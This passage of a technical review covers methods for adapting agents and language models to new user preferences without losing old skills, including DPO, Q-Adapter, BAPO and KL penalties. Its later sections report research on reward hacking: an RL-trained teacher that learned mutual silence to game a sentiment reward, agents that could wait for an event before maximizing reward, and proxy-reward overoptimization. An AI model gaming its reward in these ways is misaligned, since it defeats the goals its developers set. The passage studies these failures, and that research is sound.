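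A fixed combination has a problem similar to that of adding separately solved tasks. If the user likes a certain region of a map, Q′ may favor staying there at every step, and the agent never reaches its destination. Dynamic fusion therefore changes T′ as the agent acts:

T′ = max( T_min, T_max / (1 + exp( −(g − η) )) )

Here *g* is the preference reward collected so far, with the average over the available actions subtracted at each step. Once *g* exceeds the threshold η, T′ rises toward T_max and the preference loses influence. If the agent neglects the preference, *g* falls and the preference gains influence.

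With the settings from the map task (T = 0.4, T_min = 1, T_max = 10, η = 0), T′ starts at 5. Suppose Q is 0.1 higher for heading to the destination, and Q′ is 2 higher for heading to the preferred region. The task's advantage is 0.1/0.4 = 0.25 and the preference's is 2/5 = 0.4, so the agent goes to the region. When *g* reaches 3, T′ is 9.5 and the preference's advantage drops to 0.21, below the task's 0.25, so the agent leaves for the destination.

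| Task and measure | Task policy | Intent policy | Fixed fusion | Dynamic fusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map: steps in the preferred region, out of 20 | 0.1 | 6.5 | 3.8 | 1.5 |
| Map: reached the destination | 100% | 0.6% | 60% | 100% |
| Highway: steps in the preferred lane, out of 50 | 10.9 | 31.8 | – | 29.9 |
| Highway: driving score | 40.3 | 28.5 | – | 39.3 |
| Highway: steps in a lane to avoid, out of 50 | 10.6 | 0.0 | – | 0.2 |
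| Highway: driving score | 39.6 | 18.4 | – | 38.8 |
| Pong: time at preferred paddle positions | 8% | 90% | – | 56% |
| Pong: game score | 0.57 | 0.00 | – | 0.48 |

In highway driving, dynamic fusion lowered the driving score by about 2 percent and nearly tripled the time in the preferred lane. In Pong, it lowered the game score by about 16 percent. The paper labels the highway results as η = 0, but they are identical to its results for η = 2, where the preference is stronger. At η = 0, the car spent 25.1 steps in the preferred lane.

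Fixed fusion did equally well on the map when the preference was only to avoid a region. The adjustment matters when the agent can keep collecting preference reward. It also assumes that the user's wish can be satisfied and then no longer applies. This assumption is reasonable for "pass by the lake on the way home" but less so for "never exceed the speed limit", since obeying the limit for ten minutes doesn't make speeding acceptable afterward.

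The method needs the old recordings and the task's Q-function, which many users don't have, and it works only for agents that pick from a list of actions. No people took part in the tests; a program scored each episode without error. Palattuparambil and colleagues note that people would tire, and that the episodes they had just seen could influence their scores. In the tests, results also worsened when fewer episodes were scored.

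### Correcting a rough guess

The first two methods start from a trained policy. A Residual Reward Model (RRM) starts from a guess at the reward, r⁰, which the user must provide, and adds a learned correction:

r̂(s, a) = r⁰(s, a) + r′(s, a, r⁰(s, a))

People compare pairs of clips, A and B. RRM models the probability that they prefer A as exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B)), where R_A and R_B are the clips' total rewards under r̂. Training adjusts the correction to fit their choices, while the guess stays fixed. An agent then learns a policy from scratch using r̂. RRM therefore preserves an earlier idea of the goal, and any old skill survives only to the extent that the guess describes it.

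Cao and colleagues derive the correction from a prior belief that the true reward is close to the guess, which leads to a penalty on r′² similar to the KL penalty on policies. In practice, they drop the penalty and limit the correction to between −1 and 1 per step, so within that range it is no longer penalized for being large. The correction can reverse the order of two clips of equal length whenever their guessed rewards differ by less than 2 per step on average.

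The researchers tried three kinds of guess: a simple handwritten formula, such as the distance from the robot's hand to the object; a reward function written by the language model GPT-5; and a reward inferred from demonstrations. In simulated robot tasks, all three usually learned faster than PEBBLE, a standard method that learns the whole reward from comparisons. Agents trained on a guess alone succeeded at most 60 percent of the time in the tasks tested, while RRM reached 100 percent, even when the researchers reversed the sign of a handwritten guess. This is reassuring for a user with a poor guess, but it also means that enough feedback can overturn a good one.

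When the reward network inferred from demonstrations was fine-tuned directly on people's choices, success at pressing a button stalled at 20 percent. It reached 100 percent when the same network was kept fixed and a correction was added to it.

Most of the comparisons came from a program that knew the true reward. The experiments usually used 5,000 comparisons. With only 500, PEBBLE's success rate fell below 60 percent, while RRM's stayed at 85 percent or higher with the handwritten and GPT-5 guesses. In one test, five volunteers made the comparisons for a robot that had to open a window, with a limit of 400 comparisons. RRM again learned faster and succeeded more often than PEBBLE.

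The volunteers saw each clip's total reward as a rough guide, and the highway display in the MEReQ test showed the driver the current rewards. So neither test fully represents a user who has only a feeling that something is wrong.

A user with a trained policy but no reward could in principle use the policy's weighted log-probability as the guess, since Residual Q-Learning already treats it as a reward. Cao and colleagues did not test this. Log-probabilities can vary much more than their handwritten guesses, so the limit on the correction would have to be set carefully.

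### What silence means

When a person doesn't correct an agent, they may approve of its behavior, may not be paying attention, or may never have seen the situation that would bother them.

MEReQ treats a lack of intervention as approval. It adds each uninterrupted stretch to the examples of good behavior, except for the end, which may contain whatever made the person take over. Suppose the car is in the right lane for 40 percent of the 900 steps that it drives itself, and for 90 percent of the 100 steps that the person drives. The person's driving alone would give a target of 90 percent. Counting all 900 of the car's own steps as approved lowers the target to 45 percent. That is correct if the person didn't mind the other lanes, but if they were looking at their phone, the car stays much too close to its old behavior.

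The stopping rule has the same weakness, because the intervention rate falls when the agent improves and also when the supervisor gets bored. A simulated expert can also not intervene for reasons other than approval. In the bottle task, its rules didn't let it take over in the first 20 steps, however high the robot held the tool, but MEReQ could still count some of those steps as approved.

Ignoring silence causes a different problem. Late in training, the person takes over only to fix mistakes. A car that starts in the left of three lanes might score 0, 0.5, 1 and 1 for lane position over four steps of human control, an average of 0.63. If the policy's average over whole episodes is already 0.9, the comparison suggests that the person cares *less* about the right lane than the policy does. Adding 96 silent steps at 0.9 brings the combined average to 0.89 and nearly removes the error. This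 may be part of the reason that MEReQ's intervention rate was steadier when it used silence, although silence noticeably reduced the amount of expert control needed only in the bottle task. (The researchers attribute the steadier training to less random variation. They also kept interventions from earlier rounds, which should reduce the error too.)

The other two methods require a response each time. In Dynamic Policy Fusion, every sampled episode gets a score, so a low score means the agent rarely did what the user wanted. RRM's volunteers had to choose one clip from each pair, so when they had no preference, their answer was presumably close to random. Such answers cancel out over many comparisons, but 400 may not be enough.

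No method has direct evidence about situations that never came up. MEReQ applies its feature weights there anyway, so it extends a lane preference learned in light traffic to heavy traffic. Recordings from early training probably help Dynamic Policy Fusion, because a half-trained agent gets into situations that the finished one avoids. RRM's guessed reward still applies in new situations, but its learned correction may be wrong.

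### When the inferred preference is wrong

If the inferred reward is too large or too small, it shifts the balance between the new preference and the old behavior, just as a badly chosen β would. For example, if a person drives more strictly during a takeover than they require of the agent, the agent will give up too much of its old skill.

MEReQ can also infer the wrong reason for a driver's action. If a driver moves right because a truck is following too closely, but the feature list contains only lane position, the method learns to keep right on an empty road as well. The reference policy's speed and caution only partly protect against this error, since the car may still miss safe chances to overtake.

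In Dynamic Policy Fusion, the balance depends on the scale of the scores. Giving two points per visit instead of one doubles Q′ and strengthens the preference, unless the software rescales the scores. The balance also depends on the temperature limits, which Palattuparambil and colleagues chose by trial and error. When the car was supposed to prefer one lane and avoid another, raising T_max from 5 to 35 cut its time in the preferred lane from 21.5 to 14.4 steps and raised its time in the other lane from 0.9 to 5.3.

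Cao and colleagues measured the effect of wrong answers by reversing some of the comparisons in the button-pressing task. The baseline was MRN, another method that learns from comparisons.

| Source of the guess | Success with 10% wrong answers | Success with 15% wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| No guess (MRN) | 16% | 2% |
| Handwritten formula | 99% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 91% | 49% |
| Demonstrations | 47% | 29% |

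A good guess protected the agent from a few errors, but even the best results fell by about half when the error rate rose from 10 to 15 percent. The guess inferred from demonstrations gave the least protection. Someone who has only a trained agent could record its behavior and infer a guess from the recordings, but might get similarly weak protection.

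## How are language models adapted to new preferences without their original training data?

Most methods for adapting language models learn from people's choices between answers, much as Residual Reward Models learn from choices between clips. If the state is the text so far and the action is the next token, each action adds that token to the text. The developer knows this transition exactly, so they don't need to learn a dynamics model.

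A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. A developer who has the weights can freeze one copy as the reference policy, train another, and compare their probabilities on any text, without the original training data. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the frozen copy takes about 16 gigabytes of memory at two bytes per parameter.

A KL penalty compares the new model with the original only on the prompts the developer chooses. Suppose a company wants a more literary chatbot and trains it on prompts about novels and poems. The penalty keeps the answers to those prompts close to the original ones, but it doesn't measure changes in arithmetic, programming, other languages or the refusal of dangerous requests, which all depend on weights that the training changes. *Q-Adapter* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives this gap as the reason that models trained with a KL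 penalty can still forget a lot.

### Learning from pairs of answers without a reward model

The older way to use people's choices has two stages. The developer trains a reward model to predict the choices, then trains the language model by reinforcement learning to earn that reward, with a KL penalty. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the reward model. Their method, DPO, starts from the exponential solution for a single decision, with a whole answer *y* to a prompt *x* as the action:

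π*(y | x) = π(y | x) exp( r_R(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

Calculating Z(x) would mean summing over every possible answer. But anyone can take logarithms and solve for the reward:

r_R(x, y) = β log( π*(y | x) / π(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

Under the same model of choices as in RRM, people prefer answer y_w to answer y_l with probability σ( r_R(x, y_w) − r_R(x, y_l) ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). Both answers reply to the same prompt, so the term with Z(x) cancels. Putting the policy in training, π̂, in place of π* gives the loss for one pair:

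L_DPO = −log σ( β log[ π̂(y_w | x)/π(y_w | x) ] − β log[ π̂(y_l | x)/π(y_l | x) ] )

DPO uses the reference policy only for its probabilities for the two answers, which a program can calculate once before training starts. Each update makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, with a stronger push when the model ranks the pair in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model can degenerate without this weighting. In their tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO controlled the sentiment of text better than reinforcement learning with PPO, and did at least as well at summaries and dialogue.

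DPO works best when the preference pairs come from the reference policy. If they come from a model the developer doesn't have, Rafailov and colleagues advise first training the reference on the preferred answers. This is a drawback for someone who wants to preserve an existing chatbot, because the loss then compares the new model with one that has already moved toward the new data.

### Why a low loss can hide a large change

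The loss depends only on how far the model has shifted the probability of the preferred answer relative to that of the rejected one. Suppose a model has three possible answers to a prompt: one people preferred, one they rejected, and its usual answer, which was not in the comparison.

| Policy | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Usual answer | KL(new ‖ reference), nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0 |
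| A | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.07 |
| B | 0.009 | 0.001 | 0.99 | 0.18 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 | 1.98 |

All three policies make the preferred answer nine times as likely as the rejected one. If nine in ten people prefer it and β = 1, all three reach the lowest possible loss. Yet policy B gives the preferred answer less often than the reference did, and policy C never gives the usual answer. Each is the best KL-penalized policy for *some* reward on the usual answer, but the data contain no information about that reward. Reinforcement learning has less of this problem because it measures the divergence on the model's own answers.

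When each pair has a single label, further training can widen the gap between the two log-ratios without limit. At β = 0.1, the loss falls from 0.31 at a gap of 10 nats to 0.007 at 50 nats. β sets how quickly the loss levels off but does not limit the divergence.

### Q-Adapter: a residual Q-function learned from choices

Li, Zhang and colleagues apply Residual Q-Learning to text, where the add-on reward r_R behind people's choices is unknown as well as the basic reward. To avoid learning r_R separately, they run the residual equation backward. Any guess Q_θ at the residual Q-function implies an add-on reward:

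r_θ(s, a) = Q_θ(s, a) − γ V_θ(s′)

V_θ(s) = α̂ log Σ_a exp( [ Q_θ(s, a) + ω′ log π(a | s) ] / α̂ )

Training adds up the implied rewards over the tokens of each answer and adjusts Q_θ until the totals predict which answer people chose. A further penalty on r_θ² keeps the implied rewards from growing without limit. To write text, the program runs the frozen model and the adapter on each token and combines them:

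π̂(a | s) ∝ exp( [ Q_θ(s, a) + ω′ log π(a | s) ] / α̂ )

This turns out to be very close to DPO. The experiments use γ = 1. Solving the last formula for Q_θ and adding up r_θ over an answer makes the intermediate values cancel, as in reward shaping. If the value after the last token is zero, the total is

Σ_t r_θ(s_t, a_t) = α̂ log π̂(y | x) − ω′ log π(y | x) + V_θ(x)

V_θ(x) is the same for both answers, so it cancels in the comparison. When ω′ = α̂ = β, the remaining expression equals the quantity inside the DPO loss. Q-Adapter is therefore DPO with separate fidelity and entropy weights, plus a penalty on large rewards.

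The experiments use ω′ = 0.01 and α̂ = 1 for those weights, so the frozen model's probabilities are raised to the power 0.01 in the final policy. If the frozen model assigns one token a million times the probability of another, this term makes that token only 15 percent likelier. Li, Zhang and colleagues credit the frozen model with preserving the old knowledge, but at this weight it can contribute very little during generation.

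The adapter is a more plausible source. It is the same Llama model with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes each weight matrix and adds the product of two thin trainable matrices. The paper's code uses this adapted model's ordinary output scores as Q_θ. The product of the LoRA matrices is normally zero at the start, so Q_θ equals the original model's scores until training changes it.

### What the Llama experiments found

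In the main experiments, the researchers customized Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the Domain-Specific Preference (DSP) dataset, which contains answers in the styles of academia, business, entertainment and literature. They used LoRA to train one model per domain and method. They compared Q-Adapter with DPO, PPO plus a KL penalty, supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers, and "replay", which adds the original model's own answers to the supervised training data.

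They measured old abilities on tests of general knowledge (MMLU and the harder MMLU Pro), school mathematics (GSM8k), difficult reasoning (BBH) and instruction following (IFEval). To measure adaptation to the new preferences, they had GPT-4o compare each model's answers with the supervised model's, and corrected the results for length. The table averages the four domains.

| Method | MMLU | MMLU Pro | GSM8k | BBH | IFEval | Win rate on the new preference |
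|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 67.7 | 37.4 | 84.5 | 48.9 | 79.2 | – |
| Q-Adapter | 66.6 | 36.0 | 77.9 | 46.4 | 69.1 | 57.9% |
| Replay | 64.8 | 34.5 | 76.3 | 45.7 | 65.3 | 51.1% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 63.5 | 31.8 | 72.9 | 44.0 | 62.4 | – |
| DPO | 61.8 | 29.7 | 73.9 | 45.7 | 63.6 | 51.3% |
| PPO with a KL penalty | 62.1 | 29.0 | 62.0 | 41.5 | 52.0 | 51.0% |

Q-Adapter scored highest among the customized models in 19 of the 20 combinations of domain and test, though it still lost about 7 points in mathematics and 10 in instruction following. It also had the highest win rate on the new preference in every domain. Its lead was large in entertainment (64 percent, against 57 for PPO) but small in academia (56 percent, against 55 for replay). In the two domains that the researchers rechecked with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a DeepSeek model as judges, it again ranked first.

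PPO's averages reflect one failed run. In the business domain, its instruction-following score fell to 10 despite a KL penalty during training. In the other three domains, PPO kept about as much instruction-following ability as replay did.

The comparison with DPO is less conclusive than it looks in the table, because DPO ran at its library's default settings, including β = 0.1. To predict a 90 percent preference at that β, DPO has to change the gap between the two answers' log-probabilities by about 22 nats relative to the reference. With α̂ = 1, Q-Adapter needs its own log-probabilities for the answers to differ by only about 2.2 nats. Q-Adapter may therefore forget less because a smaller change satisfies its loss, a possibility that a DPO run at β = 1 would have tested.

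The second experiment used HH-RLHF, a dataset of people's choices between chatbot answers, with separate parts for helpfulness and harmlessness. The researchers first trained a model on the helpful part, then customized it on the harmless part. Q-Adapter and replay did comparably well on both qualities, and DPO did worse. The researchers left PPO out because its training was unstable. In one example of forgetting, the DPO model answered a request for a pumpkin pie recipe by apologizing that it had no information on pumpkin pie, while the Q-Adapter model gave a recipe.

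An earlier version of the paper gives exact figures for a similar test with Llama 3 8B. In that test, Li, Zhang and colleagues compared each customized model with the helpful model it started from, so 50 percent on helpfulness would mean no loss.

| Method | Win rate on helpfulness | Win rate on harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Q-Adapter | 42% | 71% |
| PPO | 39% | 72% |
| DPO | 7% | 67% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2% | 61% |

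PPO nearly matched Q-Adapter on both qualities. But on a short test of school mathematics, PPO and the other two baselines fell from 24 percent to below 1 percent, while Q-Adapter scored 21 percent.

Raising the fidelity weight ω′ from 0.001 to 0.03 generally made the model more helpful and less harmless, as expected, but training could become unstable at 0.1. In the earlier version, the largest value tested, 1, also gave the most helpful and least harmless model, and smaller values made little difference to harmlessness. Neither test shows how ω′ affects abilities outside the two datasets.

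Q-Adapter has to run the model twice for every token, once with the adapter and once without. Storing intermediate results for both passes saves about a quarter of the time. Llama 3.1's training used supervised fine-tuning and DPO, so the hidden reward that Q-Adapter is meant to preserve also reflects the supervised model's mistakes.

### Anchoring the model's own answers

In the three-answer example, nothing in the DPO loss protected the usual answer. Lee, Jeong and colleagues (2024), in *BAPO*, observed the same thing when they used DPO to personalize Phi-3-mini, a chat model with 3.8 billion parameters. As training separated the preferred answers from the rejected ones, the answers the model had originally given to the training prompts became less likely.

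How much the model forgot depended on the preference. Training for a literary style reduced its science knowledge more than training for an academic one. Training for concise answers reduced its humanities knowledge more than training for friendly ones, but training for friendliness noticeably lowered its honesty score. Training for the academic style raised that score.

Their method, base-anchored preference optimization (BAPO), has the original model answer each training prompt once and adds a penalty if that answer, y_b, becomes less likely:

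L_BAPO = L_DPO + λ max( 0, log[ π(y_b | x) / π̂(y_b | x) ] )

The main experiments used λ = 5. In the earlier example, the penalty would be infinite for policy C and zero for policies A and B. The penalty therefore stops the model from abandoning its usual answer, but getting it to adopt the preferred one still depends on the DPO term.

BAPO can also be read as a limit on divergence. If the original answers are random samples from the reference policy, the log-ratio inside the penalty averages to KL(reference ‖ new). Cutting off its negative values cannot lower the average, so the average penalty is at least as large as that divergence. In *RL's Razor*, this direction of KL divergence best predicted forgetting. With one answer per prompt, though, the estimate is noisy.

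Lee and colleagues report that BAPO kept knowledge scores nearly constant across preferences, while scores under DPO and several variants fell and varied much more. But preserving the old answers is not always best. Training on the DSP domains often improved MMLU scores, and in those cases the strongest method was ORPO, which has no reference model. BAPO also anchors only answers to the personalization prompts, so, like a KL penalty, it leaves answers to other kinds of prompts unanchored.

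### Changing the balance while the model writes

A developer who has both the original and the trained model can adjust the balance between them without more training. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (2024) uses the same relation between the best policies for different β as *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation*, but applies it after training. If π̂ is the best policy for β, the best policy for β/λ is

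π_λ(y | x) ∝ π(y | x)^(1−λ) π̂(y | x)^λ

At λ = 0 this is the original model, and at λ = 1 it is the trained one. Values between 0 and 1 act like a stronger KL penalty, and values above 1 act like a weaker one. The earlier example of halving β corresponds to λ = 2.

The formula is exact for whole answers if the trained model has reached the best policy. But a program can't list every answer, so in practice it mixes the two models' scores for the next token:

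score_λ(a | s) = (1 − λ) log π(a | s) + λ log π̂(a | s)

The token-by-token rule doesn't account for what happens later in the answer. For λ between 0 and 1, the exact formula makes a token less likely if the two models' continuations after it would differ strongly, and the rule misses this effect. Adding separately solved control tasks fails for a similar reason. A developer can still use the rule to try many values of β with little compute, then retrain at the most promising one.

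Other methods need no trained second model, because the user states the preference in the prompt. Let *p* be an instruction such as "answer formally". The model's probabilities with and without *p* show which tokens the instruction favors, and the simplest approach amplifies the difference:

π̂(a | s) ∝ π(a | s, p) [ π(a | s, p) / π(a | s) ]^κ

This is the exponential solution again, with the log-ratio as the add-on reward and κ as 1/β. Suppose the instruction raises a token's probability from 0.02 to 0.08 and the other tokens' probabilities shrink in proportion. Setting κ = 1 then raises the token's probability further, to about 0.27. *Amulet* (2025) builds on this contrast but treats each token as a separate small optimization problem and solves it in several steps.

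The table gives average scores for four stated preferences with the model Mistral-7B. "LA" is an earlier method that also works during decoding.

| Preference | No instruction | Instruction only | LA | Amulet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Formal | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Pleasant | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Complex | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.38 |

The instruction alone barely changed the scores, so amplifying it helped. Amulet's extra optimization beat LA on only one of the four preferences, and it sometimes lowered the score. With Qwen2-7B on one dataset, the score for complex answers fell from 0.37 without any instruction to 0.33 with Amulet. All of these scores measure how well answers fit the new preference, not whether they are correct. For a preference like sycophancy, a higher score could mean less accurate answers.

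### Adapters and averaged weights

LoRA is popular mainly because it trains far fewer parameters than full fine-tuning. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a rank of 8 means training 65,536 parameters instead of 16.8 million. Removing the adapter also restores the original model exactly. While the adapter is on, however, it affects every prompt, and even a small adapter can do a lot of damage. In the Q-Adapter experiments, DPO with LoRA on the literature data lowered the MMLU Pro score from 37 to 26.

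Newer adapters are designed to confine the change to the inputs that need it. In *Neutral residues*, Talla, Grave and Jegou (2025) add new blocks to a model that is learning another language, and train them to output almost nothing on text in its original language, English. They report a significantly better trade-off between learning the new language and keeping English than with full fine-tuning, LoRA or ordinary adapters. They argue that full fine-tuning and LoRA often force such a trade-off because they add no capacity to the model. Their method needs some English text, but it can come from any source, so the original training set can stay private.

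An adapter might forget less because its changes are smaller or because they apply only to some inputs. To tell these explanations apart, *When to Adapt* (2026) compares a conditional memory adapter with LoRA at one-tenth and one-hundredth of the usual learning rate, both on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. At one-tenth of the usual rate, LoRA learns the new task about as well as the conditional adapter, so a difference in forgetting between them would be hard to attribute to how much each had learned. Many papers on forgetting lack this useful control.

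Weight averaging takes the opposite approach and shrinks the change everywhere. If θ stands for the original weights and θ̂ for the trained ones, the averaged model has weights

θ_λ = (1 − λ) θ + λ θ̂

For a LoRA adapter, averaging the weights multiplies the added matrices by λ. If a model's scores were a linear function of its weights, this would give the same result as mixing the scores token by token. Real networks are not linear, so the two methods agree only when the change in weights is small. An averaged model needs to run only once per token instead of twice.

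In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin and colleagues found that simply averaging the models from before and after preference training gave a better trade-off than a wide range of other methods. They improved on this by choosing a separate averaging ratio for each group of layers. Li, Zhang and colleagues object that ratios fitted on a small dataset can get stuck at a poor local solution. Using a single ratio avoids most of that risk, and a developer can choose it by testing a few values on the abilities that matter.

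### Should training keep the KL term at all?

Reasoning models learn by trial and error on problems whose answers a program can check. Several 2025 recipes for training them left out the KL penalty. Yu, Zhang and colleagues argue in *DAPO* that the penalty is unnecessary because a model learning to write long chains of reasoning may have to move far from its starting point. Liu, Chen and colleagues add in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that the penalty is usually used to keep the model where a learned reward is accurate, whereas a program that checks answers is accurate everywhere. Dropping the penalty also saves the memory and computation that the frozen copy uses.

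In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues reply that the first argument applies to models fresh from pretraining. They started from a model that could already reason coherently, and found that the penalty helped keep long training runs stable and the model's answers varied. But they also replaced the reference policy with a recent copy of the model from time to time, so their penalty, like Zhang's, does little to limit total drift.

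DeepSeek's late 2025 report on its V3.2 model found that the best penalty strength varies by subject, and that mathematics can benefit from a weak penalty or none.

The evidence on forgetting is mixed. In *RL's Razor*, reinforcement learning preserved old abilities without a KL penalty. Shah and colleagues found that a correctly placed KL penalty works better than GRPO's version, but that comparison alone doesn't show that using a penalty is better than using none.

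None of the arguments for dropping the term is about keeping old skills. A laboratory that trains a base model to do mathematics may not mind if the model's casual conversation changes, but a company that customizes a finished chatbot probably does. The company also usually trains on people's choices, which makes the reward uncertain. The reasons given in *DAPO* and *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* therefore mostly don't apply to it.

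## When does staying close fail to keep what mattered?

A company that customizes a finished chatbot has good reasons to keep the KL penalty. But the penalty protects an old skill only if the reference policy's probabilities reflect that skill and the changes that would damage it substantially increase the divergence. The score for the new preference can also be wrong, and the penalty can preserve habits the user wanted to remove.

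### A reference that is a poor guide to the old task

Methods based on Residual Q-Learning treat an unlikely action as a harmful one. Suppose an imitation policy has learned from a driver who takes the same street home 99 percent of the time out of habit, and stops at a certain red light 99 percent of the time because running it is dangerous. With a fidelity weight of ω′, either exception incurs a penalty of 4.6ω′ (ln 99 ≈ 4.6) relative to the usual action. An add-on reward for saving time large enough to change the route is therefore also large enough to make the car run the light. Equal probability ratios would mean equal harm if the reference were an optimal maximum-entropy policy, but in an imitation policy they mean only that the driver made both exceptions equally rarely.

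Li and colleagues model the reference as a maximum-entropy policy to allow for demonstrators who don't always act optimally. They contrast their problem with one in which an imperfect expert guides a learner whose reward is known. There, a learned value function can show when the expert is unreliable, but this check isn't available in policy customization because the basic reward is unknown.

Testing a reference policy's average actions isn't enough to show whether staying close to it will work. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* reports an experiment that fixed those average actions at a level that earned 60 percent of the best possible performance and varied only the spread around them. As the spread shrank, the gradients exploded and returns fell. The paper reports that a different class of reference policy fixes the problem.

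An imperfect reference can still be useful. The agents in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* nearly always landed their spacecraft, although the reference policy's fixed spread didn't indicate which errors matter. In such cases the fidelity term keeps the agent near its usual actions. This is enough for some tasks, but it wasn't for Hopper and Ant, which lost much of their basic reward.

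### States the reference never saw

In situations missing from its training, a reference policy can be too confident or too unsure. An overconfident imitation policy might be nearly certain to keep its usual speed on a flooded road, so the KL penalty would be high for braking. An unsure policy might spread its probability evenly over 20 actions, and the penalty for always taking any one of them, however dangerous, would then be only 3.0 nats (ln 20).

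*Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) describes the second kind of failure in image generators. Reinforcement learning pushes the generator toward images that the reference model covers poorly. The penalty is weak there, and discrepancies accumulate over the denoising steps.

A strong penalty helps by making the agent less likely to leave familiar states, but it can't help if meeting the new requirement takes the agent into unfamiliar ones, or if the environment has changed since the reference policy was trained.

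### How much a few nats can buy

Suppose the reference policy produces some outcome with probability *q*, and the new policy produces it with probability *f*. The smallest divergence that allows this is

KL = f ln( f/q ) + (1 − f) ln( (1 − f)/(1 − q) )

The new policy achieves this minimum if it keeps the reference policy's proportions among the answers with the outcome and among those without it.

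| Share of answers with the outcome | Divergence if the reference does it 1 time in 1,000 | Divergence if the reference does it 1 time in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.014 nats | 0.08 nats |
| 10% | 0.37 nats | 1.1 nats |
| 50% | 2.8 nats | 6.2 nats |
| 100% | 6.9 nats | 13.8 nats |

A modified agent that always produces an outcome the original produced one time in a thousand diverges from it by 6.9 nats. That is within the 10-nat target that Ziegler and colleagues used for positive text. Spread over an answer of 1,000 tokens, it is about 0.007 nats per token, which looks negligible on a chart of average divergence.

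One reply is that many bad changes affect the whole answer. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) proves that if a degenerate strategy requires a minimum deviation from the reference model at a constant share of positions, its total divergence grows in proportion to the answer's length. A deviation of 0.1 nats at 300 of 1,000 tokens would add up to 30 nats. But many changes need only one large deviation, because the reference model is likely to continue them once they have begun. If a chatbot opens its answer in French, the reference model is also likely to continue in French, so only the opening adds much divergence.

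### Why imitators leave room for bad behavior

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this weakness is serious when the reference imitates people, as a language model trained to predict text does. The penalty measures distance from the imitation, not from the people the user trusts. Suppose people never take a closed road, and the imitator takes it with probability 0.001. The divergence of the people from the imitator, which the imitator's training minimizes, is only 0.001 nats. A new policy that always takes the closed road is 6.9 nats from the imitator but infinitely far from the people.

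Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about how people behave and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. For any hypothesis in which people behave normally, there is another in which they behave normally until some event occurs and then act to maximize the agent's reward. Until the event occurs, both hypotheses make the same predictions, so no amount of data can distinguish them. If the second program is Δ bits longer, it has at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the first. An agent that waits for the event and then maximizes reward therefore diverges from the imitator by at most about Δ ln 2 nats, however long it runs afterward.

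The extra length depends mainly on how complicated the event and the reward function are to describe. More training data rules out events that have already occurred, but others always remain, and Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest remaining event grows extremely slowly. Makers of self-driving cars face a practical version of this problem, since cars keep encountering unprecedented road conditions even when the datasets are enormous.

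The bound may be loose for real systems. If the extra program took 1,000 bits, the bound would allow a divergence of about 690 nats, far above the usual limits for one answer. But the theorem covers an agent's whole lifetime, and at 10 nats per answer it reaches 690 nats after 69 answers.

To test whether something similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues had the language model Mixtral-8x7B write conversations between a teacher and a student. An agent trained by reinforcement learning chose the teacher's words and earned reward when a sentiment classifier rated the student's replies as positive. Mixtral without this training served as the reference policy, and the network's design capped the agent's total divergence from it at 10 or 20 nats per 256-token conversation.

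The teacher learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, so mutual silence was a safe strategy. Most of the teacher's divergence came from the first few silences, after which Mixtral itself assigned a high probability to more silence. With 20 nats of divergence, the teacher also switched from double to single spacing, which fit more replies into the conversation. GPT-3.5 Turbo rated the original model's teacher better than the 10-nat teacher in 85 percent of comparisons, and better than the 20-nat teacher in 89 percent.

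When the researchers lengthened the conversations but kept the same limit on total divergence, silence was about as frequent as before with a limit of 10 nats and more frequent with a limit of 20, although the divergence *per token* had fallen. They conclude that developers should watch the total divergence.

The experiment supports the claim that an agent can lock in a simple behavior with little divergence from its existing policy. As Cohen and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't confirm that strategies require little divergence because they earn nearly the maximum reward, since silence is simple for other reasons. The reward was also cruder than one a company would use.

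Their remedy is a more cautious imitator. It keeps all the hypotheses that remain plausible after training and gives each action the *lowest* probability that any of them gives it. Suppose three plausible models of a driver give these probabilities:

| | Straight on | Turn | Closed road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Model 2 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| Model 3 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
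| Cautious imitator | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0 |

The last row sums to 0.78, and the imitator asks a person for help the remaining 22 percent of the time. If one of the plausible models is correct, any policy's divergence from the cautious imitator is at least as large as its divergence from the real driver. In that case, a policy within the limit can never take the closed road. Requests for help become rare over time, but nobody yet knows how to compute such an imitator for a large model. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might approximate it, but they hesitate to recommend this where a mistake could be catastrophic.

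### When the score for the new preference is wrong

The risks discussed so far come from the reference policy or the distance measure. A mistaken reward gives the agent an incentive to exploit weaknesses in both.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements of how this happens in language models. They let a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for human judgment and called its scores the gold reward. They then trained smaller proxy reward models on its choices between answers, and trained GPT-3 models to earn the proxy reward. As KL divergence grew, the proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose and then fell. With *d* for the square root of the divergence and constants *a* and *b* that depend on the proxy, the gold reward followed

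gain from reinforcement learning = d (a − b log d)

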